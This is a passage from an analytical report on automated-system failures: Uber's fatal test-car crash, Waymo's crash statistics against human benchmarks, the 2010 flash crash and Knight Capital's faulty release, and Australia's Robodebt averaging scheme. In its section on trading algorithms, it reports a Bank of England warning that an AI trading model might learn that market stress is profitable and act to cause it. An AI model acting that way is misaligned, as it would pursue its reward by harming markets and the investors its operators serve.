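The NTSB, which investigated the crash, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 108 metres away, travelling at about 43 miles per hour, and hard braking would have stopped it in about 30 metres. But the software kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

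The software detected 1.2 seconds before the impact that a collision was imminent. It then waited a second, because Uber had added a delay to stop false alarms from causing sudden braking. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking to keep the two systems from interfering with each other.

The only other safeguard was the operator, who was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about automation complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one.

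Like Boeing, Uber had assumed that a person would catch what the software missed. Its reasons for removing the other protections were understandable, since a test car that brakes for every false alarm endangers the cars behind it. But each change made safety depend more on one person's attention during hours of uneventful driving.

### Waymo's record and the human benchmark

Waymo has removed the supervising driver. The company grew out of Google's self-driving car project and opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By July 2026 it operated in 11 American cities, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Remote staff can give a car information in unusual situations.

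By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
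| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93 per cent rarer, and those that injured cyclists were 86 per cent rarer. The most serious category contains only about three Waymo crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. This difference is hard to explain by chance, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, far below 58.

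Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where the company operates. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so the researchers weight each district by its share of Waymo's driving. They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The second rate is the fair comparison for a Waymo that collides with another company's car.

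The benchmark for injuries also includes crashes not reported to the police. Waymo uses a national estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, which multiplies the human rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82 to 74 per cent. Waymo's advantage is just as large for airbag and serious-injury crashes, where the figures include no such correction.

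Waymo's own staff carried out this analysis, although they publish the data and have described their methods in peer-reviewed journals. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide an independent check in *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS preprint. They studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent (confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent).

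The three researchers' main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count. Driverless car companies had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers often don't report it. The researchers therefore read a description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes. If they had kept them all, Waymo's rate would have been about 7.4 crashes per million miles, almost twice the human rate.

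The result depends heavily on a subjective judgment about which crashes were reportable, but that judgment would have to be very wrong to reverse it. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes. To reach that number, Teoh and colleagues would have had to misjudge 139 of the 308 crashes they excluded, although they had already counted doubtful cases as reportable. The airbag figures are a useful second check because identifying whether an airbag deployed doesn't require a subjective judgment.

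The benchmark for human drivers also depends on the area chosen. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. They averaged over the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, and did not add unreported crashes. Even against this lower figure, Waymo had 76 per cent fewer injury crashes in the city. In Austin, where Waymo had only just started, its overall crash rate was 3 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but the comparison is based on only two crashes.

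The improvement differs by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169, and these make up almost half of its remaining injury crashes. In the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, a Waymo hit the car in front twice and was hit from behind 13 times. Like ABS, Waymo's technology does little to prevent other drivers from running into the back of the car.

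Waymo's injury rate is lower partly because about half of its reportable crashes in the IIHS study happened with nobody on board. But an empty car can still injure a pedestrian, and the airbag figures do not depend on passengers. Empty driving matters more for the risk per trip. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, the injury crash rate per mile with a passenger would double to 1.34, which is still about a third of the benchmark.

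Robotaxis could also add to traffic. If their injury crash rate is 82 per cent lower, they can drive more than five times the car miles they replace before the total number of injury crashes rises. When passengers would otherwise have taken a train, nearly all of the risk from the robotaxi trip is added risk.

An average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who drive drunk, tired or while texting. Teoh and colleagues defend the comparison because it reflects how people really drive, but add that beating the average does not make a car "safe". A study of insurance claims by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo also compared Waymo with drivers of recent models, a stricter benchmark. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models, so having newer cars explains little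 of the difference.

### Why deaths are still too rare to compare

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small. The reason is easiest to see with a fleet that has had no deaths at all. Let λ be the human rate of deaths per mile and n the number of miles the fleet has driven. If the fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, and deaths occur independently, the probability of seeing none is

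P(0) = e^(−λn)

To be 95 per cent confident that the fleet is no worse, this probability must be no more than 0.05. Solving for n gives

n = −ln(0.05) / λ

The death rate usually cited for the United States is 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (2.996/0.0000000109) without a death. Each death would increase the number of miles required.

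| Deaths | Miles needed for 95% confidence of being no worse |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the first figure, but they were not free of deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the human death rate also counts deaths in crashes involving drivers who were not at fault.

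The rate of 1.09 is also a poor benchmark for Waymo, because it covers all American roads, including freeways, and counts each death once. The IIHS study counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher partly because a fatal collision between two cars is counted twice, once for each driver. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was lower than this, a fleet would need only about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, but average human drivers would have had a 33 per cent chance of the same result.

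Proving that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes longer than proving that it is no worse. If the fleet's true death rate is 80 per cent below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, it needs a little under 600 million miles to have at least an 80 per cent chance of proving that it is safer. If its rate is 20 per cent lower, it needs about 13 billion miles. A modest improvement could save thousands of lives a year nationwide and still be too small to detect in a large taxi company's records.

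All these calculations treat the miles as interchangeable. Waymo pools miles from many versions of its software because each version alone would have too few, so the record describes an average of past systems. Most of the miles were driven on city streets without much snow. TechSpot reports that Waymo recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis because they could drive into construction zones on freeways. A fault like this affects the whole fleet, and 271 million miles on other roads would do little to reveal it.

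In the meantime, data on serious injuries can help, because they are more common than deaths and often have the same causes. Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results come from the company itself and only cover situations in which human drivers failed. A machine may have fatal crashes that people would never have had, as Uber's car did when it failed to correctly identify a woman with a bicycle.

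### Fear, trust and the safety people demand

In a survey by the motoring association AAA in early 2025, about six in ten American drivers said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. Only 13 per cent said they would trust one, up from 9 per cent a year earlier.

People also want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. Peng Liu and colleagues found in 2019 that residents of the Chinese city of Tianjin wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe before they would tolerate them. Azim Shariff and colleagues suggested in 2021 that one reason is that most people believe they drive better than average, so a car slightly safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves.

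Waymo already meets the Tianjin standard for some harms. An 82 per cent reduction makes injury crashes between five and six times rarer, and crashes with serious injuries are about 19 times rarer. But the respondents were judging the risk of death, for which the data are not yet good enough. Given the lower injury rates, someone who takes a Waymo across Phoenix probably fears injury too much compared with the same trip in an ordinary car. It is harder to say that fear of rare, unfamiliar failures is mistaken.

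Holding driverless cars back until they are very safe also does harm, because people continue to crash in the meantime. Waymo cites a model by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which introducing slightly safer cars early prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument is strong if early crashes do not set the technology back. But Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes involved. These were the crash in Tempe and one in 2023, when a car run by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

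Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state highway safety offices, considers such reactions excessive. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause. Smart Cities Dive quotes him as saying that data from millions of miles should count for more than a single viral video.

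His point is reasonable for Waymo, where one more crash would barely change the rates, but less convincing for a small fleet. Suppose a company's test cars have driven 3 million miles when one of them kills someone. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about a 3 per cent chance of causing a death in that distance, so a single fatal crash is a serious warning. Companies other than Waymo publish little or nothing about their mileage, so outsiders cannot tell whether a bad crash was typical.

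People are most likely to underestimate the risk in cars they already own. Level 2 systems do most of the driving on a good road, and each uneventful trip makes supervision seem less necessary. The word "self-driving" makes this worse because people use it for both these systems and driverless taxis. In experiments by Biswas and colleagues, people carried their opinion of an AI from one task to another. Similarly, a good ride in a Waymo might make someone trust a Level 2 car more, even though the driver must still notice any pedestrian the system misses.

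## Trading algorithms and the flash crash of May 2010

Driverless taxis mostly crash one at a time, so crashes per mile are a reasonable measure of their risk. Trading programs, however, react to one another, and together they can create a risk that none of them would pose alone. In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), testified that the Dow Jones index lost 573 points in five minutes.

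The SEC, which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, jointly investigated the crash. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces the summary of their report. The regulators' explanation does not depend on a program having malfunctioned.

### The sale that a fund delegated

A mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against further losses. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. If share prices fall, a fund that has sold E-minis gains on the contracts roughly what it loses on the shares they cover. The regulators did not name the company, but MarketWatch reports that many people blamed the Kansas firm Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intended to disrupt the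 market.

The company could have hired a broker to arrange the sale or entered the orders by hand. Instead it used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, defended the orders as legitimate and consistent with market practice. Such a program sells slowly when the market is quiet and faster when it is busy, which is cautious only if high trading volume means there are plenty of buyers.

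For an earlier sale of similar size, the same company had combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that time, while the whole sale on 6 May took about twenty minutes.

The company had not chosen that speed directly. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues analysed all E-mini trades during main trading hours from 3 to 6 May. On the first three days, about 99 contracts traded per second. At that pace, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken 2 hours and 20 minutes to finish. It sold about seven times faster because everyone else was trading more.

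### From 2:32 to 3:00 p.m.

Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled the markets before the program started. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts to sell. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have accumulated. The E-mini falls about 3 per cent. |
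| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7 per cent. |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon starts to rise. |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes. |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices. |

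High-frequency traders use programs that buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding much for long. They were among the first to buy the contracts the fund sold, but they soon resold them. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts, which together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, while the fund was selling 75,000. Other firms bought E-minis while selling shares to profit from small price differences. Their trades spread the fall in prices from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York.

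By 2:45:28, buyers' standing orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. The exchange's computer then stopped trading for five seconds because the next trades would have moved the price too far. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Buyers came back, and an auction set a new starting price. The fund's program sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts while prices were recovering, so heavy selling was harmful only while buyers were scarce.

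### How trading volume fed back into the selling rule

The program counted every trade as a sign of demand, including trades in which high-frequency traders resold the contracts it had just sold them. Let sₜ be the number of contracts the program sells in minute t, and let k be the number of times other traders resell each of them within that minute. If all other trading amounts to O contracts a minute, total volume is

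Vₜ = O + (1 + k)sₜ

and the program's sales in the next minute are

sₜ₊₁ = 0.09Vₜ

Suppose other trading stays at 20,000 contracts a minute. The program starts by selling 9 per cent of that, or 1,800 contracts. If traders resell each contract five times, volume rises to 20,000 + 6 × 1,800 = 30,800, so the program sells 9 per cent of that, or 2,772 contracts, in the next minute. The table shows how the program's sales change from minute to minute for different numbers of resales.

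| Resales per contract | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 | 1,962 | 1,977 | 1,978 | 1,978 |
| 5 | 1,800 | 2,772 | 3,297 | 3,580 | 3,913 |
| 11 | 1,800 | 3,744 | 5,844 | 8,111 | keeps growing |

Sales level off if 0.09(1 + k) is less than 1, which means fewer than about ten resales per contract. Above that, each contract sold leads to more than one further sale a minute later. In the real market, traders did not resell every contract a fixed number of times, and much of the extra volume came from people reacting to the news. But the example still shows why testing the selling program alone would not have revealed the danger, since k depends on other firms' programs. Those firms were also being prudent by their own standards, because they resold contracts to keep their holdings small.

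A minimum price would have broken the loop by stopping the program's sales once the E-mini fell below it. But the fund would then have remained partly unprotected, presumably a risk it wanted to avoid.

### Shares that sold for a penny

The E-mini was already recovering when trading in many individual shares broke down. Firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had programs that paused automatically after extreme price moves so that staff could check the data. This is a sensible precaution for one firm, but when many firms paused at about the same time, sellers could find hardly any buyers. Some firms switched to manual trading, but their staff could handle only some of the shares because volume had risen almost tenfold. Bainbridge had warned of the same problem in industrial plants, where people have to take over from automated systems when the work is hardest.

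Some orders were then filled at "stub quotes", prices far from the market that firms post only because they have to quote something. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for $100,000. But over 98 per cent of the shares traded in those twenty minutes changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price.

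Many of the extreme trades came from small investors, some of whom had left stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a share falls to a chosen price. Someone with a $40 share and a stop at $36 might expect to lose about $4 at most. But once the share reaches $36, the order sells at whatever price is available, which could be one cent. The exchanges later cancelled the trades that were at least 60 per cent off, but not smaller losses such as the sale of a $40 share for $20.

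### The dispute over causes

CME Group objected that the fund's contracts made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 5 per cent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. The fund sold more than half of them while prices were rising. In a separate analysis, CME Group argued that the futures market had stayed orderly while share trading was at its most disorderly. At the height of the crash, the E-mini's price range within a minute was sometimes only a fifth that of a fund tracking the same index.

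The 5 per cent figure is compatible with the regulators' account. The program based its sales on the previous minute's volume, so if volume doubled within a minute, its sales were only 4.5 per cent of the new total. A share of total volume also understates the program's influence, because most other traders were buying about as much as they sold. Until 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts net, including 35,000 sold by the program, while those adding to their holdings bought about 50,000. Without the program, the other sellers would have sold about 45,000, slightly less than the buyers bought. This comparison is rough because some people bought in response to the fall in price.

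High-frequency traders were also suspected of contributing to the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between these traders' holdings and prices did not change significantly as the market fell. This is evidence that their programs did not behave abnormally, but a strategy that is harmless on most days can still worsen a shortage of buyers. The traders sold 2,000 contracts into the falling market because their usual limits required it. The study also does not provide fully independent support for the regulators' account, because the regulators had drawn on an early version of it.

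Its data covered only completed trades, so it could not detect orders that traders placed and then cancelled. In April 2015, the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in west London, of using such orders to help create the conditions for the crash (CFTC, 2015). Sarao had used "spoofing", which means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. His program placed large sell orders a few price steps above the market and moved them whenever the price moved, so that hardly any went through.

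Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he admitted gaining at least $12.9 million over several years. In a civil case, a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his orders on 6 May made up 20 to 29 per cent of all standing orders to sell E-minis, and the court found that they had contributed to the extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he received a year of home detention in 2020, after four months in jail, partly because he had helped the government identify other cheats.

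He was guilty, but it is unclear how much he contributed to the crash. He cancelled the orders at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest fall began, though they may already have scared off buyers. He also switched the program on about 3,650 times over the years, including on the two days before the crash, without a comparable collapse. Fortune (2016) describes a study by a former SEC commissioner and two professors that examined trading by the millisecond and found it "highly unlikely" that his orders caused the crash. CME Group (2015) repeated that the futures market had not caused it, though as an exchange it has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

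The fund's sale wasn't enough to cause the crash on its own either, because the market had absorbed two sales of at least the same size in the previous twelve months. The most plausible explanation is a combination of nervous investors, few buyers, a large sale made without regard to price, and traders who could hold little of what the fund sold. Sarao may have made the shortage of buyers somewhat worse.

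### Knight Capital's faulty release

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes because of an error in its own system. The SEC described the cause in a 2013 order. A Knight technician forgot to install new software on one of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on a function Knight had stopped using years earlier but never deleted. On the forgotten server, the setting switched that function on again.

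The function sent out orders to fill customers' requests but no longer registered when they had been filled, so it kept sending more. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and the old function started running on those too.

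Knight could have found this fault by comparing its servers, and a cap on its total position could have limited the loss. Neither check would have helped the fund in 2010, whose program had no such fault. Knight bore most of the loss from its own mistake and needed a $400 million rescue within days, whereas many who sold at absurd prices in the flash crash had nothing to do with the programs that set it off.

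### What circuit breakers changed

The United States already had circuit breakers, rules that pause all share trading after a large fall, but Schapiro explained that even the Dow's 9.16 per cent drop from the previous day's close was too small to trigger them. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of pauses for individual shares. If a share in the S&P 500 moved 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes on all American exchanges.

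From 2013, price bands replaced these pauses. Trades can't take place too far above or below a share's average price over the previous five minutes, and trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of the band. This should prevent most penny trades, rather than leaving them to be cancelled afterwards. The threshold for stopping the whole market also fell, to a 7 per cent drop in the S&P 500. The index fell that far on four days in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A market-wide pause gives buyers time to return, but the index still closed 12 per cent down on one of those days.

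Trading pauses can also cause trouble when many happen together. On 24 August 2015, trading paused nearly 1,300 times across 471 shares and funds. Firms that trade a fund against the shares it holds could not price the fund properly while some of those shares were paused, so they had less reason to correct its price. In 2010, individual firms' pauses in their own trading had similarly reduced the number of buyers.

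### Cheaper trading and programs that act alike

Automated trading has made ordinary trades cheaper. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, used the New York Stock Exchange's gradual introduction of automatic price quotes in 2003 to separate the effect of algorithms from other changes. They found that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, especially for large companies, but left open whether it helps as much in turbulent markets. High-frequency traders may keep part of the saving for themselves. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders tended to buy just before prices rose and sell just before they fell, apparently at the expense of slower traders.

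Suppose that automation saves investors 0.02 per cent of the value of each trade, and that anyone who sells during a flash crash loses 10 per cent. Investors gain overall if fewer than one in 500 of their trades is such a sale. On these assumptions, a crash lasting a few minutes every few years costs most investors little compared with what automation saves them, and part of what sellers lose goes to other investors who buy at low prices. But an investor whose stop-loss order sold at half price still lost heavily, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that a longer crash could bankrupt firms that other firms depend on.

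Central banks worry that AI could make such a crash more likely. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and all sell at once under stress. It added that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. The flash crash is only a partial precedent, because its programs followed different rules and amplified one another's effects. Programs with similar rules could run out of buyers even without that feedback.

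In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, to run stress tests for AI-driven market shocks. A joint test could reveal how prices and other firms' programs react to a program's orders. Firms' own tests usually miss these reactions, because a firm can easily check how its program would have traded on past prices, but those prices are fixed.

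## Australia's automated welfare debts

The Australian government took years to cancel the debts that resulted from a programme known as Robodebt. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, compared benefit records with tax records and demanded money from people who seemed to have under-reported their income. The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based only on averaging a person's income.

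### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week

People on Australian benefits report their earnings every fortnight because the law bases each fortnight's benefit on that fortnight's earnings. Employers tell the tax office how much they paid each worker over a longer period, often the whole financial year. If the employer's figure is higher than the total the worker reported, the worker may have been overpaid benefits, or may have earned the difference while not on benefits.

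The department had looked for such mismatches for years before Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an official inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, described the older method in an overview reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Each year, officers picked about 20,000 files in which the mismatch was largest and an overpayment most likely. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employers to provide more detailed pay records. The department might claim money back only after these checks.

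Under Robodebt, the tax figure was enough to create a debt unless the recipient disproved it. The software found the mismatch and sent the recipient a request to explain it online. If the recipient gave no satisfactory explanation, the software calculated the debt. The department intended most cases to involve no officer, which gave the software direct control.

The department's officers used to review 20,000 files a year. At that pace, the 866,857 reviews it planned for three past financial years alone would have taken 43 years. The department tried the new approach with staff in 2015, and in September 2016 it began sending 20,000 letters a week through the online system.

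### How averaging turned honest reports into debts

Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights without claiming benefits, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. They correctly report no income while on benefits, and the employer correctly reports A$13,000 for the year. Averaging spreads this over all 26 fortnights, at A$500 each.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
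|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent under-reporting per fortnight | None, as the person claimed no benefits | A$500 |

The person now seems to have hidden A$6,500 of income. Averaging also understates their income by A$500 in each fortnight they worked, but this does not cancel the error because they received no benefits in those fortnights.

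The size of the debt depends on how quickly benefits fall as income rises. Suppose people can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing benefit, and lose 50 cents of it for every dollar above that. An income of A$500 reduces the benefit by 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 over 13 fortnights. With the 10 per cent penalty the department could add, someone who owed nothing would receive a demand for A$2,860.

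More generally, let b(x) be the benefit for a fortnight in which someone earns x, and let xₜ be the income they reported for fortnight t. If an employer paid them Y in total and the software spreads this over n fortnights, the supposed overpayment is

D = Σ [b(xₜ) − b(Y/n)]

where the sum runs over the fortnights on benefits in which the average was higher than the reported income. D is zero for an honest person who earns the same amount every fortnight. It is also zero in the example if the employer gives the exact dates of the job, because n is then 13 and all the income falls in the fortnights of work. But employers did not have to be more precise than the financial year, and exact dates would not have helped people with irregular shifts.

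Averaging could also hide a real overpayment. Someone might earn A$1,000 a fortnight during 13 fortnights on benefits, report only A$500 of it each time, and neither work nor claim for the rest of the year. Their income averaged over the full year would be A$500 a fortnight, which matches what they reported, so the software would find no debt. Whether it found a debt therefore depended on how steadily people had worked as well as how honestly they had reported.

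In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge said that ministers and senior officials should have seen the problem, since many people on benefits do casual or part-time work that does not last all year. The software also sometimes deleted declared income, or counted the same job twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name.

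### The recipient as the only check

Joel Townsend, a specialist in administrative law, told LSJ that the system shifted the burden of proving whether a debt existed from Centrelink to recipients. They had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their former employers had gone out of business. The department left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would respond online.

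The new burden also gave the department less reason to be selective. Checking a doubtful mismatch used to take an officer's time, so it made sense to leave weak cases alone. Under Robodebt, the recipient did most of the work, and the department could send another letter with very little effort.

No officer checked the result, so only the recipient could catch a false debt before the department raised it. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people responded. If people with false debts responded at the same rate, about 60 per cent of those debts would be raised even if everyone who responded corrected the error. The Royal Commission similarly concluded from the pilot results that 60 per cent of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate, in a passage reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

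Responding did not always help. Some people logged on and confirmed the employer's figure because it was their correct income for the year. The website did not warn them that the software would then spread that income evenly over the period and might bill them based on the result. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

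### What officials thought they were risking

Ministers and senior officials were mainly concerned about overpayments. The government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, most of it from Robodebt. The first 866,857 reviews were expected to bring in A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 each. But a mismatch is not necessarily an overpayment, and officers had already examined the 20,000 most promising files for each year under review. The Royal Commission thought those checks had probably found most of the money there was to find.

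Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, said he would be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), Holmes wrote that welfare fraud was in fact minuscule.

The department had plenty of warnings about the other risk, that it would demand money people did not owe.

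| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, doubt that averaging is consistent with the law. | The proposal that Cabinet approves in March 2015 does not mention averaging and says that no new law is necessary. |
| 2015 | Most people in the pilots do not make contact. | The department launches the online system without properly evaluating the pilots. |
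| December 2016 to January 2017 | Journalists, welfare groups and a Centrelink worker report false debts. | The department makes some improvements but keeps averaging. Ministers defend the programme. |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice says that averaging is not permissible. | Nobody has the advice finalised or acts on it. |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advises that averaged tax data cannot prove a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. | The government stops relying on averaging alone in November. |

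An outside review made Robodebt look safer than it was. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported that the programme's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers cited the report for years when responding to critics. But officials had misled the Ombudsman about the 2014 legal advice, claiming that the department had since changed its plans to address the lawyers' concerns.

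The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two senior officials had acted corruptly, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people, including Morrison. The Royal Commission had earlier criticised him for allowing Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why a proposal that needed a change in the law suddenly no longer needed one.

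Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger helps explain why the many warnings had little effect. For the officials, the main risk was missing the savings target. The danger of a false debt fell on recipients, who had no say in the design. According to the Royal Commission, the department did not consult welfare organisations about how the programme might affect people.

The department also measured success by the number of reviews and the amount saved, so a false debt looked like a success, particularly if the recipient paid it. Throughout 2016, officials told the minister about record savings but not about their own staff's concerns. When tribunal members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, the department recalculated that person's debt from other evidence and continued averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so other recipients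 could not easily learn that people with similar debts had won.

Officials and recipients were different people under the old system too, but an officer who called a recipient about a mismatch might have learned immediately that the person had been out of work for half the year. The distinction also does not explain everything, because some officials knew the programme was probably unlawful. They had less to lose from ignoring this than the recipients did.

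### Debts, refunds and compensation

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each, according to the judgment approving the latest settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of roughly A$1,970 each. In 2020 it promised to refund this money and cancel the remaining debts.

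The government mostly refunded the averaged debts without working out what each person had owed, so it is unknown how many were wrong. The debts were unlawful because averaging could not prove them, but some of the people did owe money. The Federal Court of Australia counted about 202,000 others in the class action whose debts were based on payslips, bank statements and similar evidence, so overpayments were a real problem.

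To collect the debts, the department deducted money from people's benefits, used private debt collectors, and took tax refunds, mostly through automatically generated orders. Some people first heard of their debt from a collector. Many told the court about anxiety, financial hardship and shame at being treated as cheats, and some described thoughts of suicide. The Royal Commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them, but the total number is uncertain. The Commission found that these deaths led at most to reviews of the individual cases, not of the programme. The latest settlement includes compensation for people who became mentally ill after losing someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed materially to the death.

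In 2021 the court approved A$112 million in compensation for almost 400,000 people. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* reports that more than half of them received less than A$300. The judge thought there was little evidence at the time that officials had known the programme was unlawful. The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen, that supported a new claim that officials had known or had not cared. In 2025 the government agreed to settle that claim for another A$475 million, plus up to A$73.5 million in costs, so no court has ruled on it.

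Beach approved this settlement in June 2026. SBS reports that about 125,000 people will share the money. Most can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment, which may pay much more but takes longer. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the first individual payments will come in mid-2028, almost nine years after averaging stopped.

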